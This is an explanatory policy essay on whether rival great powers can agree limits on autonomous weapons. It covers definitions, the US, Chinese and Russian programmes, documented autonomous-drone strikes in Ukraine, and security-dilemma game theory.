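# Can Rival Great Powers Limit Autonomous Weapons? Arms Control, Mutual Suspicion and the Security Dilemma

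## What is an autonomous weapon, and what could a limit restrict?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The United States, China and Russia are all working on such weapons, and each government cites the others as a reason. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that covers weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the parties gave themselves two more years in November 2026 to write an instrument on autonomous weapons and left open whether it would be legally binding.

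Governments disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, listed the definition among the main points of disagreement in Geneva. A limit binds only the weapons that fall under its definition, so states arguing over the definition are also arguing over which weapons they would have to give up.

### What the weapon does

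Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a weapon is autonomous if it selects its own target, whether or not it looks like the mechanical soldier that the phrase "killer robot" suggests. The weapon carries sensors and a stored description of what it should attack, and it strikes when the sensors detect a match. The person who launched it may not know which object it will hit, or when or where.

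None of this requires artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy, a flying munition that attacks radars, could do it in the early 1990s. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch the Harpy into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, picks up radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence signatures, and dives on the radar if they match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

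Much military equipment is unmanned or automatic but not autonomous in this sense. A remotely controlled drone may fly two thousand kilometres from its pilot, but the pilot still watches through its camera and decides what to hit. Automatic navigation lets a drone plan a route or hold its course without satellite signals, but does not select its targets. Targeting software analyses sensor data and recommends targets to an officer, who accepts or rejects them.

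That last boundary is the weakest, because an officer who approves recommendations faster than anyone could check them makes the decision on paper but hardly in practice. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that governments should count software that assigns targets to a fleet of drones and orders the strikes as an autonomous weapon, even though it carries no explosive itself. They argue that such software will soon select and engage targets without an operator, and that a definition covering only the drone would leave the software making the lethal decision outside the rules on testing and accountability.

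Military writers usually describe the human role by its position in a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks on its own, but a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack. The same aircraft can switch between these modes without any change to its hardware, because the human role depends as much on orders and settings as on engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop.

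### One drone, four definitions

The most detailed official definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise in June 2026. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons with a human on the loop, who can interrupt them, because the weapon still selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. The directive does not cover mines.

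This directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although people often think it does. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles are exempt from the review. All autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no formal definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that they keep it vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

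The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon more simply, as one that selects its targets and applies force to them without human intervention. It regards even mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

China took a very different line in a working paper of 2018. It listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

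- lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill;
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the whole task;
- impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the device once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, so that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions beyond what people expected.

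On the usual reading a weapon must have all five. It is hard to think of a general who would want one.

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which prepares texts for the treaty's parties, has been working on its own definition. The draft of May 2025 covered weapons that "select and engage" targets, and many delegates wanted to put "identify" before those verbs. Delegates argued over the word for two years, and it was among the most contested issues at the September 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners. The worry was that, with that verb included, a government could have a person perform a token part of the identification and then claim that its weapon fell outside the text. The chair restored "identify" in December 2025 and, as a safeguard, added that a weapon still counts if a human operator merely sets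 the parameters of its targets, as shown in the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025).

In September 2026 the chair recorded how the group understood its final wording. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, he explained that whether a weapon meets the definition depends on its capability, whatever its designers intended. Delegates had considered definitions based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. He also distinguished between a group of targets that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a formation they have spotted, and a class of targets within which the weapon selects. The definition includes weapons that select within a class.

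Suppose the enemy jams a small attack drone's radio link after the pilot has locked it on to a truck, and the drone homes in on that truck without a signal. None of the four definitions covers this case, because a human chose the target and the machine only finished the flight. If the jamming comes before the pilot has chosen a target, and the drone then searches the area and dives on the first vehicle resembling its stored images, the American, Red Cross and expert-group definitions all cover it. China's does not, because although nobody can recall the drone, it attacks only certain objects and learns nothing along the way. In a third case, an army buys the drone with the searching software on board but orders its pilots always to choose the target themselves.

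| Definition | Homes on the truck its pilot chose | Searches and picks a vehicle after jamming | Can search alone, but orders require a pilot to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 2023 | Outside (semi-autonomous) | Inside | Outside, if the military intends no other use |
| Red Cross | Outside | Inside | The wording leaves it open |
| Expert group, September 2026 | Outside | Inside | Inside |
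| China, 2018 | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The right-hand column is the difficult one for arms control. The Pentagon classifies weapons partly by how they are intended to be used, while the expert group classifies them by what they can do. A rival who captures or photographs the drone cannot see its orders and cannot easily see its software.

Real operations are even less clear. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that a scout aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected. Under a related Pentagon rule from 2012, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft that lost contact were not allowed to select and engage targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The 2023 version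 of that passage omits this requirement, though the general distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons remains.

### What the law of war already demands

International humanitarian law governs conduct in war, regardless of who started it. It requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. It applies to all weapons, including autonomous ones, and its duties fall on people and states because a machine cannot bear them.

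Lawyers disagree about how a commander can discharge these duties without knowing what the weapon will hit. The Red Cross holds that humans must make the legal judgement at activation for every strike the weapon might carry out. Sari objects in his Lieber Institute essay that this cannot work as stated, because attackers must verify the particular object they are about to strike, and at activation there is no particular object yet. Somebody may have established that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the object the sensor detects could be a civilian vehicle. So the machine has to do some of the verifying, or no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the Red Cross itself does not draw.

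I think most readers would agree that Sari's logic is stronger, but his objection doesn't defeat the Red Cross's practical remedy. The Red Cross proposes strict limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and situations of use, so that a commander can foresee what the weapon might encounter. A weapon limited to warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea for an hour leaves much less to verify than one that circles a town all day.

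### What a limit could restrict

Most proposals in Geneva concern use and targets. A limit on use might set how long and over what area a weapon may search, or require that a person can stop it. A limit on targets might forbid autonomous attacks on people while allowing them on radars, missiles or ships. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, asks for a similar combination of bans and restrictions.

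These proposals mainly aim to protect civilians and soldiers from machines. They would do less about what rival great powers fear from each other. A ban on targeting people would still allow the Harpy and much of what a navy would want for fighting another navy.

A limit on deployment could keep armed autonomous boats and aircraft a set distance from a rival's coast and ships, to reduce the risk that a chance encounter might lead to shooting. Numerical limits could cap how many such weapons each side holds, though they would be hard to count because a drone's autonomy can be a software setting. To shield nuclear forces, governments could promise that a person will make every decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which would restrict their own command systems. They could also promise to keep autonomous craft from trailing the submarines that carry a rival's nuclear missiles, which would restrict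 how they use conventional weapons.

"Autonomous military production" has two meanings. It can mean making autonomous weapons, which workers may well do by hand, or it can mean automated factories, in which machines do most of the work and the product may be an ordinary artillery shell with no autonomy. A cap on making autonomous weapons would restrict one type of arms, while a cap on automated arms factories would restrict how fast a state can produce arms of any type, and so how quickly it could attempt breakout, a rapid build-up beyond an agreed limit before the other side can respond. A state could accept either cap and refuse the other. Automated production also involves civilian industry, since a plant that makes motors and circuit boards for delivery drones could supply a military assembly line.

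### Promises of different strength

Arms control is an agreed limit on having, making, deploying or using a weapon. It does not require the parties to be friends or to disarm. Verification is how they check that everyone is keeping to the limit, using methods such as satellite photographs and factory inspections.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline between commanders or advance notice of a test, that makes a state's behaviour easier to interpret without changing its arsenal. If an autonomous boat malfunctions and strays towards a foreign frigate, a call explaining the malfunction may be more useful at that moment than a treaty.

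A legally binding rule creates an obligation under international law for the states that accept it, usually by ratifying a treaty, but no international police force will compel a great power to comply. A non-binding rule, such as a political declaration, depends on reputation and the expectation that others will reciprocate. Governments can adopt or drop one quickly. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records four options the expert group has considered: a binding instrument, a political declaration, a non-binding technical document that compiles existing law and good practice, and no new legal measures. The group's 2020 chair observed that states could combine some of these.

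How strict a rule is doesn't determine how firmly it binds. Two presidents could declare a tight numerical cap without a treaty, while a treaty could require only appropriate care. Even a text that says "must" may not create new obligations. When Turkey said in September 2026 that it was ready to join consensus on the expert group's text, its delegate stated, according to the United Nations transcript, that every "must" in it reflected existing obligations and that the text created no new ones.

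## What are the great powers building, and how autonomous is it?

Human pilots control the types of drone that armies use most today, though in some of them software flies the last few hundred metres. Drones that search for targets on their own also exist, but the public evidence for them comes from a handful of cases, most of them in Ukraine. None of the three great powers publishes how many it holds. Governments do publish plans and budgets, but these have been a poor guide to what soldiers receive.

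### American orders and American deliveries

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She wanted the programme, Replicator, to offset China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Three months later, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described immense technological and personnel challenges. When the deadline arrived in August 2025, press accounts put deliveries in the hundreds. Not every Replicator weapon selected its own targets. The first one the Pentagon named, the Switchblade 600, is a small flying munition whose operator picks the target on a screen.

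The Pentagon then turned to simpler drones in much larger numbers. Its Drone Dominance Program, announced in December 2025, was to start with 30,000 one-way attack drones at about $5,000 each and reach 150,000 in the last phase at about $2,300 each. Companies test commercial models in realistic battlefield scenarios, and the winners can receive orders shortly afterwards, according to Asianet Newsable's *ONDS, AVAV, KTOS, RCAT, UMAC Stocks Rise Overnight*. A soldier steers most drones of this type by video, so buying them would not necessarily give an army more autonomous weapons, although a software update might later make some models autonomous.

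For 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that inherited Replicator, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). That is about 240 times the $226 million the group had the year before. Asianet Newsable gives $74 billion for autonomous and counter-drone technology together, but some of that would pay for counter-drone defences, which no proposed limit would cover. These are requests to Congress, so they show what the Pentagon wants. Even if Congress approved them, that much money could not be turned into weapons within a year.

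Defense Secretary Hegseth has also been reorganizing the offices that buy drones. In July 2026 he put unmanned systems under a single manager who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would have "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), which suggests powers over equipment and careers like those of the army or navy. The United States has 11 combatant commands, the newest of which, Space Command, was created in 2019 (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

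For now the command consists of a planning team, an approved mission and a list of dates. Hegseth called the team Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and a first working capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The start-up money depends on a budget bill whose passage was in doubt in late October (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

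### What the Pentagon's rules require

Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, mainly because its procedures require it to reissue, update or cancel every directive after ten years. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, told reporters that the changes were relatively minor, according to Breaking Defense. He added that the directive does not cover science and technology work, which includes laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. A team can therefore build and fly an experimental weapon that selects its own targets before the senior review begins.

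Reviewers are meant to check that a weapon works as intended, stays within a geographical area, lets an operator terminate an attack, and resists enemy manipulation, according to a letter to Hegseth from Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona. Outsiders cannot tell how strictly reviewers apply these tests. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Some weapons never need the full review because the military fields them as semi-autonomous, although their software could run without an operator. Only policy prevents these weapons from operating autonomously, according to Just Security.

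The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's own guidelines for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of the ten posts it was allowed. The survey answers are harder to interpret than the staffing figure, because ten projects are too few to give a rate for the whole department, some were at an early stage, and the guidelines come from a 2021 memo without the force of the directive.

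In June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also directs the national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, and calls for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a person on the loop could satisfy. It does not require a person to approve an attack, and it mentions human oversight only once, in a criticism of America's competitors for neglecting it.

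The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon had published no new directive by late September, and no report of one has surfaced since, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version and the revision's changes are not publicly known. The memorandum points towards faster fielding, which could mean fewer tests, fewer signatures or only shorter deadlines.

Gallego objected to the hurry on military grounds. A hastily fielded weapon might kill American troops, or civilians in a country that hosts American bases, and the host might then close those bases. An adversary could also trick the weapon into causing such an incident. If he is right, the Pentagon has a selfish reason to test carefully even without an agreement with a rival.

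In April 2026 the Pentagon had already approved, without announcing it, a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified but not public, and Bloomberg described it in a June report that NDTV republished. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

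These sentences come from a chapter on the future of targeting. They do not authorise any weapon, and the same edition warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That can be true of today's AI tools without contradicting the forecast. It is harder to reconcile with older equipment such as the navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, which can detect, select and shoot at incoming missiles by itself when its crew sets it to do so. The official presumably did not count such automation as AI.

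Human approval can also become cursory even when people formally remain in the loop. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that US Central Command claimed its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the campaign in early 2026, with the help of AI-assisted systems. That averages about one target every minute and a half. But many officers work in parallel and planners prepare some targets months ahead, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a given target.

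Some suppliers have tried to set their own limits. NDTV reports that Anthropic, an American AI company whose tools the Pentagon uses on classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that humans make the final decision to use force. The company argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Under NSPM-11, agencies must now ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. A supplier can still decline a contract, but the memorandum leaves it few ways to restrain the military once it has signed one.

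### China shows hardware and sells components

China has published no equivalent of the Pentagon's directive and no count of the drones it has delivered to its forces. Outsiders piece its programmes together from parades, state television, trade shows and tenders.

China's displays of uncrewed weapons are impressive. In 2020 a state-owned electronics company released video of a truck firing small attack drones from 48 tubes. In December 2024 the navy launched the Sichuan, an amphibious assault ship with an electromagnetic catapult, and sea trials began in November 2025. Analysts expect the ship to carry mainly drones. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the armed forces showed uncrewed combat aircraft and large uncrewed submarines. The Jiu Tian, a jet-powered drone of about 16 tonnes, first flew in December 2025, and Chinese state media say it can release a swarm of smaller drones in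 flight.

This evidence shows that China is building ways to carry and launch large numbers of drones, but it shows much less about how autonomous they are. Formation flying shows that drones can hold their positions, which drones in commercial light shows also do. To know whether a swarm selects its own targets, an observer would need to see what it does after the link to its operator is lost, and Chinese state media do not broadcast that test in a form that anyone could check.

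Tenders are somewhat better evidence, because the buyer intends to pay. Georgetown University researchers found 343 AI-related contracts, many for uncrewed vehicles, in public Chinese military procurement records from 2020. But a tender for target-recognition software shows only that an officer wanted it, not that it works or that a unit uses it. The most sensitive purchases also never appear in public records.

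China's strongest position is in components. It made about 94 percent of the world's sintered permanent magnets in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, and more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Small electric drones use these magnets in their motors and these batteries for power. There is no equally solid figure for drone motors themselves, but wreckage suggests that Chinese parts are widely used abroad. Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a Russian V2U attack drone and found Chinese parts from the motors to the batteries, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

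Ukrainian manufacturers buy from many of the same Chinese suppliers. American law bars certain Chinese components from military drones, and American firms have begun making motors, cameras and flight controllers for that protected market. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. It can therefore slow a rival's drone production by delaying licences, without a treaty or inspections, but its rivals are working to end their dependence on Chinese supplies.

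### Russia and Ukraine: mass first, autonomy second

The only evidence from a long war between large drone forces comes from Russia and Ukraine. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian industry had made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, and Ukraine's government claimed about 2.2 million for the same year. Both governments have reason to exaggerate, and both figures combine tiny quadcopters with larger aircraft. The effect of drones on the battlefield is less doubtful. The Straits Times reports that they account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties. Pilots control most of those drones.

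Jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy. A pilot controls a drone over a radio link, which the enemy can jam, often just as the drone descends towards its target. Engineers can avoid this by connecting the drone to the pilot with an optical fibre, which keeps the pilot fully in control but limits range and snags on trees. They can also put a small computer on board, usually to finish an attack on a target the pilot has already chosen, so the drone is still not an autonomous weapon. Auterion, which makes such guidance kits, agreed in 2025 to supply Ukraine with 33,000 of them under a Pentagon contract.

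Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, looked at systems that needed a human to choose the target but could already navigate alone, keep flying under jamming and complete the strike. The computer that completes the strike could also choose the target, but that would take better recognition software and a decision to trust it. Vadym, a developer in Ukraine who gave only his first name, says in The Public's *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines* that his team can switch on such a function but needs more experience and feedback from the troops to know when it is safe.

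Russia appears to have automated navigation first. International Business Times reports that Russia's V2U drone compares its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because Ukrainian jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable. The drone also carries a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, and Ukrainian intelligence assesses that the V2U can select targets. Another model, the MS001, which Ukrainian forces intercepted in the Sumy region, has the same computer.

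In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile as well. Its markings showed a manufacturing date of March 2025, three years into Western export restrictions, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia and cannot track each one after resale. Ukraine estimates that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

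There is no published figure for the share of Russia's drones that carry these computers. A few wrecks show that Russia uses the equipment in combat, but not that it has deployed it on a mass scale. A computer capable of selecting targets may also have been used only to steer the drone.

### Has a machine killed without a human decision?

For decades, weapons such as the Harpy and the Phalanx have attacked radars, missiles and other objects that no person has individually picked out. Whether weapons have attacked people this way is more contested. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode.

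A stronger claim became public on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown to the front in 2024 in what he called "Terminator mode". They had instructions to destroy everything they encountered in an area, and two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal. In AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he said the drones had no video feed or other link to their operators, and his company has not repeated the trial.

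If he is right, software chose which people to kill. But the account comes largely from him, and he sells drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. He spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. That makes it less likely that he invented the story, but the details may still be wrong. Since the drones sent nothing back, the count of two dead must come from another source, perhaps a reconnaissance drone. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the event as unconfirmed.

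The test would also show less about machine judgement than the name suggests. A drone ordered to kill everything in an area does not have to tell a soldier from a farmer, because the humans who drew the boundary had already assumed that everyone inside it was an enemy.

There is physical evidence for the other case. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front, and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. According to a New York Times investigation, as reported by The Insider, operators had sent the drone towards that station, and it selected a target by itself on the final stretch. Investigators believe its software had been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone exploded at a nearby building after failing to get around it.

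Proto Thema's *Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία* reports that the recovered drones had cameras but no antennas for remote control, and that none of the roughly five others flying with this one emitted radio signals. That rules out a pilot steering by radio in the final stage of flight. Unencrypted data on a recovered module included pictures of the terrain and code listing the types of object the system was trained to attack. This is the best evidence that the software selected targets as well as navigating. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computer hardware was its own. The rest of the analysis is consistent, but it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are not neutral.

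Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. A human had decided to attack the petrol station, and the software selected which part to hit. The drone counts as autonomous under the expert group's definition because it selects within a class of objects, but a government using the Pentagon's wording could argue that its operators had chosen a specific group of targets. Neither this drone nor the Ukrainian quadcopters learned anything on the battlefield, as Homeland Security News Wire points out, so neither would meet China's 2018 definition.

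It is well documented that software made the final choice in the Zaporizhzhia strike, which killed people the software had not targeted. The Ukrainian test, if it happened as described, is the clearer example of a machine choosing human targets, but the evidence for it is weaker. Neither case shows that any army makes such attacks routinely.

### How far do machines make the weapons?

Much drone production is done by hand. Ukrainian volunteers have assembled attack drones at kitchen tables from mail-order parts, and larger workshops also rely on people soldering by hand. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that Russia's biggest factory for long-range attack drones, at Alabuga in Tatarstan, had recruited students and young women from Africa to staff its assembly lines.

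Hand assembly has advantages in this war because both sides change radios, cameras and software every few weeks to escape the other's jamming. A worker can learn a new layout in an afternoon, while a robot line needs new tools and programs. American firms planning mass production also expect to hire workers. Anduril promised more than 4,000 jobs when it announced a large weapons factory in Ohio in January 2025.

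Automation has gone further for products that rarely change, such as artillery shells. In May 2024 the US Army opened a plant in Mesquite, Texas, where Turkish-made machines form shell bodies with few workers, and set a target of 30,000 a month. The plant was still behind schedule in 2025, and it makes only the metal bodies, which other plants fill with explosive. None of the three countries has been shown to have a factory where machines handle the whole process from raw material to finished weapon.

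Automated civilian production lines already make drone parts such as circuit boards, battery cells and camera chips by the million, and workers do only the final assembly by hand. China has the most of this capacity. It installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, nearly all of them in factories that make cars, electronics and other civilian goods.

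## Why might both sides arm when both would prefer limits?

Two states that would both prefer limits may still arm because what one does to protect itself makes the other less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. American planners have to allow for the chance that China will convert its civilian factories to make weapons, even if nobody in Beijing intends it, while their Chinese counterparts have to allow for the attack drones that the Pentagon hopes to buy in bulk. Each government can honestly call its own preparations a precaution, but they give the other a reason to prepare further.

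Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how states that prefer limits can still end up arming, starting from the fact that no higher authority enforces agreements between them. Householders can put bars on their windows without alarming their neighbours, but states have fewer harmless ways to protect themselves, because forces that can defend a country can usually hurt others too. Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, so Germans had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

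Uncertainty about the future makes the problem worse. A government may be convinced that its rival is peaceful today, but its rival's current leaders cannot bind their successors, and weapons take years to build. So it arms against what the rival might become. The rival sees the weapons without knowing the motive, and arms as well. Both end up poorer and no safer than before.

### When does restraint pay?

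Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to build a new kind of autonomous weapon. Each prefers that both hold back, which it values at 4 points. Arming alone is worth 3, because the advantage is useful but the weapons cost money and alarm neighbours. If both arm, each gets 2. A state that holds back while its rival arms gets 0.

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint brings 4 points if the rival holds back and nothing if it arms, or 4p on average. Arming brings 3 points if the rival holds back and 2 if it arms, or 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2 on average. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ p + 2, which means p must be at least 2/3. A state that sees a 60 percent chance of the rival holding back will therefore arm, although it would prefer that neither side did. If its rival reasons the same way, both get 2 points when they could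 have had 4.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. All the hunters prefer the stag, so one leaves his post only because he fears that another will.

If a state caught unarmed gets −4 instead of 0, perhaps because it would lose a war, restraint is worth 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4, and the threshold rises to 6/7. Jervis considered the fear of being caught unarmed the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive a rival's cheating can wait and see before it arms. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could worry less than Austria about trouble on the continent, because Britain was an island and Austria had strong neighbours all around. Today the United States could absorb a surprise attack by Chinese drones more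 easily than Taiwan could.

If arming alone is worth 5, a state does better by arming, however much it trusts its rival to hold back. Arming brings 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival arms. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states still prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming, but each would most like to be the only one with the weapon.

| Situation | Both hold back | Arm alone | Both arm | Hold back alone | Trust needed |
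|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Defeat awaits the unarmed | 4 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 6/7 |
| Early warning leaves time to catch up | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Mutual arming becomes more costly | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Arming alone pays best | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | No level suffices |

In a stag hunt, the problem is trust, and both states would hold back if they could prove their intentions to each other. The states' interests conflict in a prisoner's dilemma, so each is tempted to arm even with proof that its rival will hold back. An agreement then needs some way to detect and punish cheating. Repetition can provide part of this, because a state that cheats now loses cooperation later. Jervis argued that a repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore comes to resemble a stag hunt. He also recommended splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side loses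 much if the other cheats once.

Governments sometimes think in these terms. Jervis quotes a 1903 memorandum by a British army officer, W. G. Nicholson, about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson compared what would happen if only Britain built railways there, if only Russia did, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, but never mentioned the possibility that neither country would.

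### Do drones favour attack or defence?

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether a rival can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

If a defender can offset each dollar spent on attacking forces for less than a dollar, an arms build-up tends to die down, because each response is smaller than the increase that provoked it. If attack is cheaper than defence, the build-up continues. In a crisis, if striking first brings a large advantage, even a peaceful government may attack for fear of waiting too long. A mistaken belief in that advantage can have the same effect. In 1914 most European leaders thought that attack would bring a quick victory, so they raced to mobilise, but trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

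When defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, a peaceful state can buy the defensive kind without threatening anyone, and its purchases also show that it is peaceful. Jervis counts a weapon as defensive if it can keep an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's territory, as with a line of forts. The most dangerous world is one in which attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, and the safest is one in which defence has the advantage and the weapons can be told apart. He thought that most periods of history fell in between, with defence stronger but the weapons hard to tell apart.

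The evidence on whether cheap drones favour attack or defence is mixed. On the front line in Ukraine they seem to help the defender, because vehicles that cross open ground are easy to find and hit. Jervis discussed a similar case, the anti-tank missiles of the 1970s, which cost $20,000 each and could destroy a half-million-dollar tank. Analysts first concluded from the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 that such missiles had restored the advantage of defence. Closer study of the war cast doubt on this, and Jervis did not reach a firm conclusion. Similar caution is sensible about Ukraine, because minefields, artillery and a shortage of infantry also slow attackers there.

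Long-range drones fly over the front to strike power stations and factories. The attacker can choose any of these targets, so the defender has to protect them all. Suppose an attack drone costs $5,000 and an interceptor drone costs $2,500. If half the interceptors hit, the defender spends $5,000 for each drone it destroys, which matches the attacker's cost. If only one in five hits, the defender spends $12,500. A defender with only million-dollar missiles would spend 200 times as much as the attacker, even if every missile hit. The real hit rate depends on weather, jamming and software, so the cost ratio may change within months.

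Interceptors can help an attacker, although they look defensive because they have to wait for something to come at them. Jervis pointed out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield. Interceptors that protect a city from its rooftops would also help an armoured column invade if they were carried on trucks behind it.

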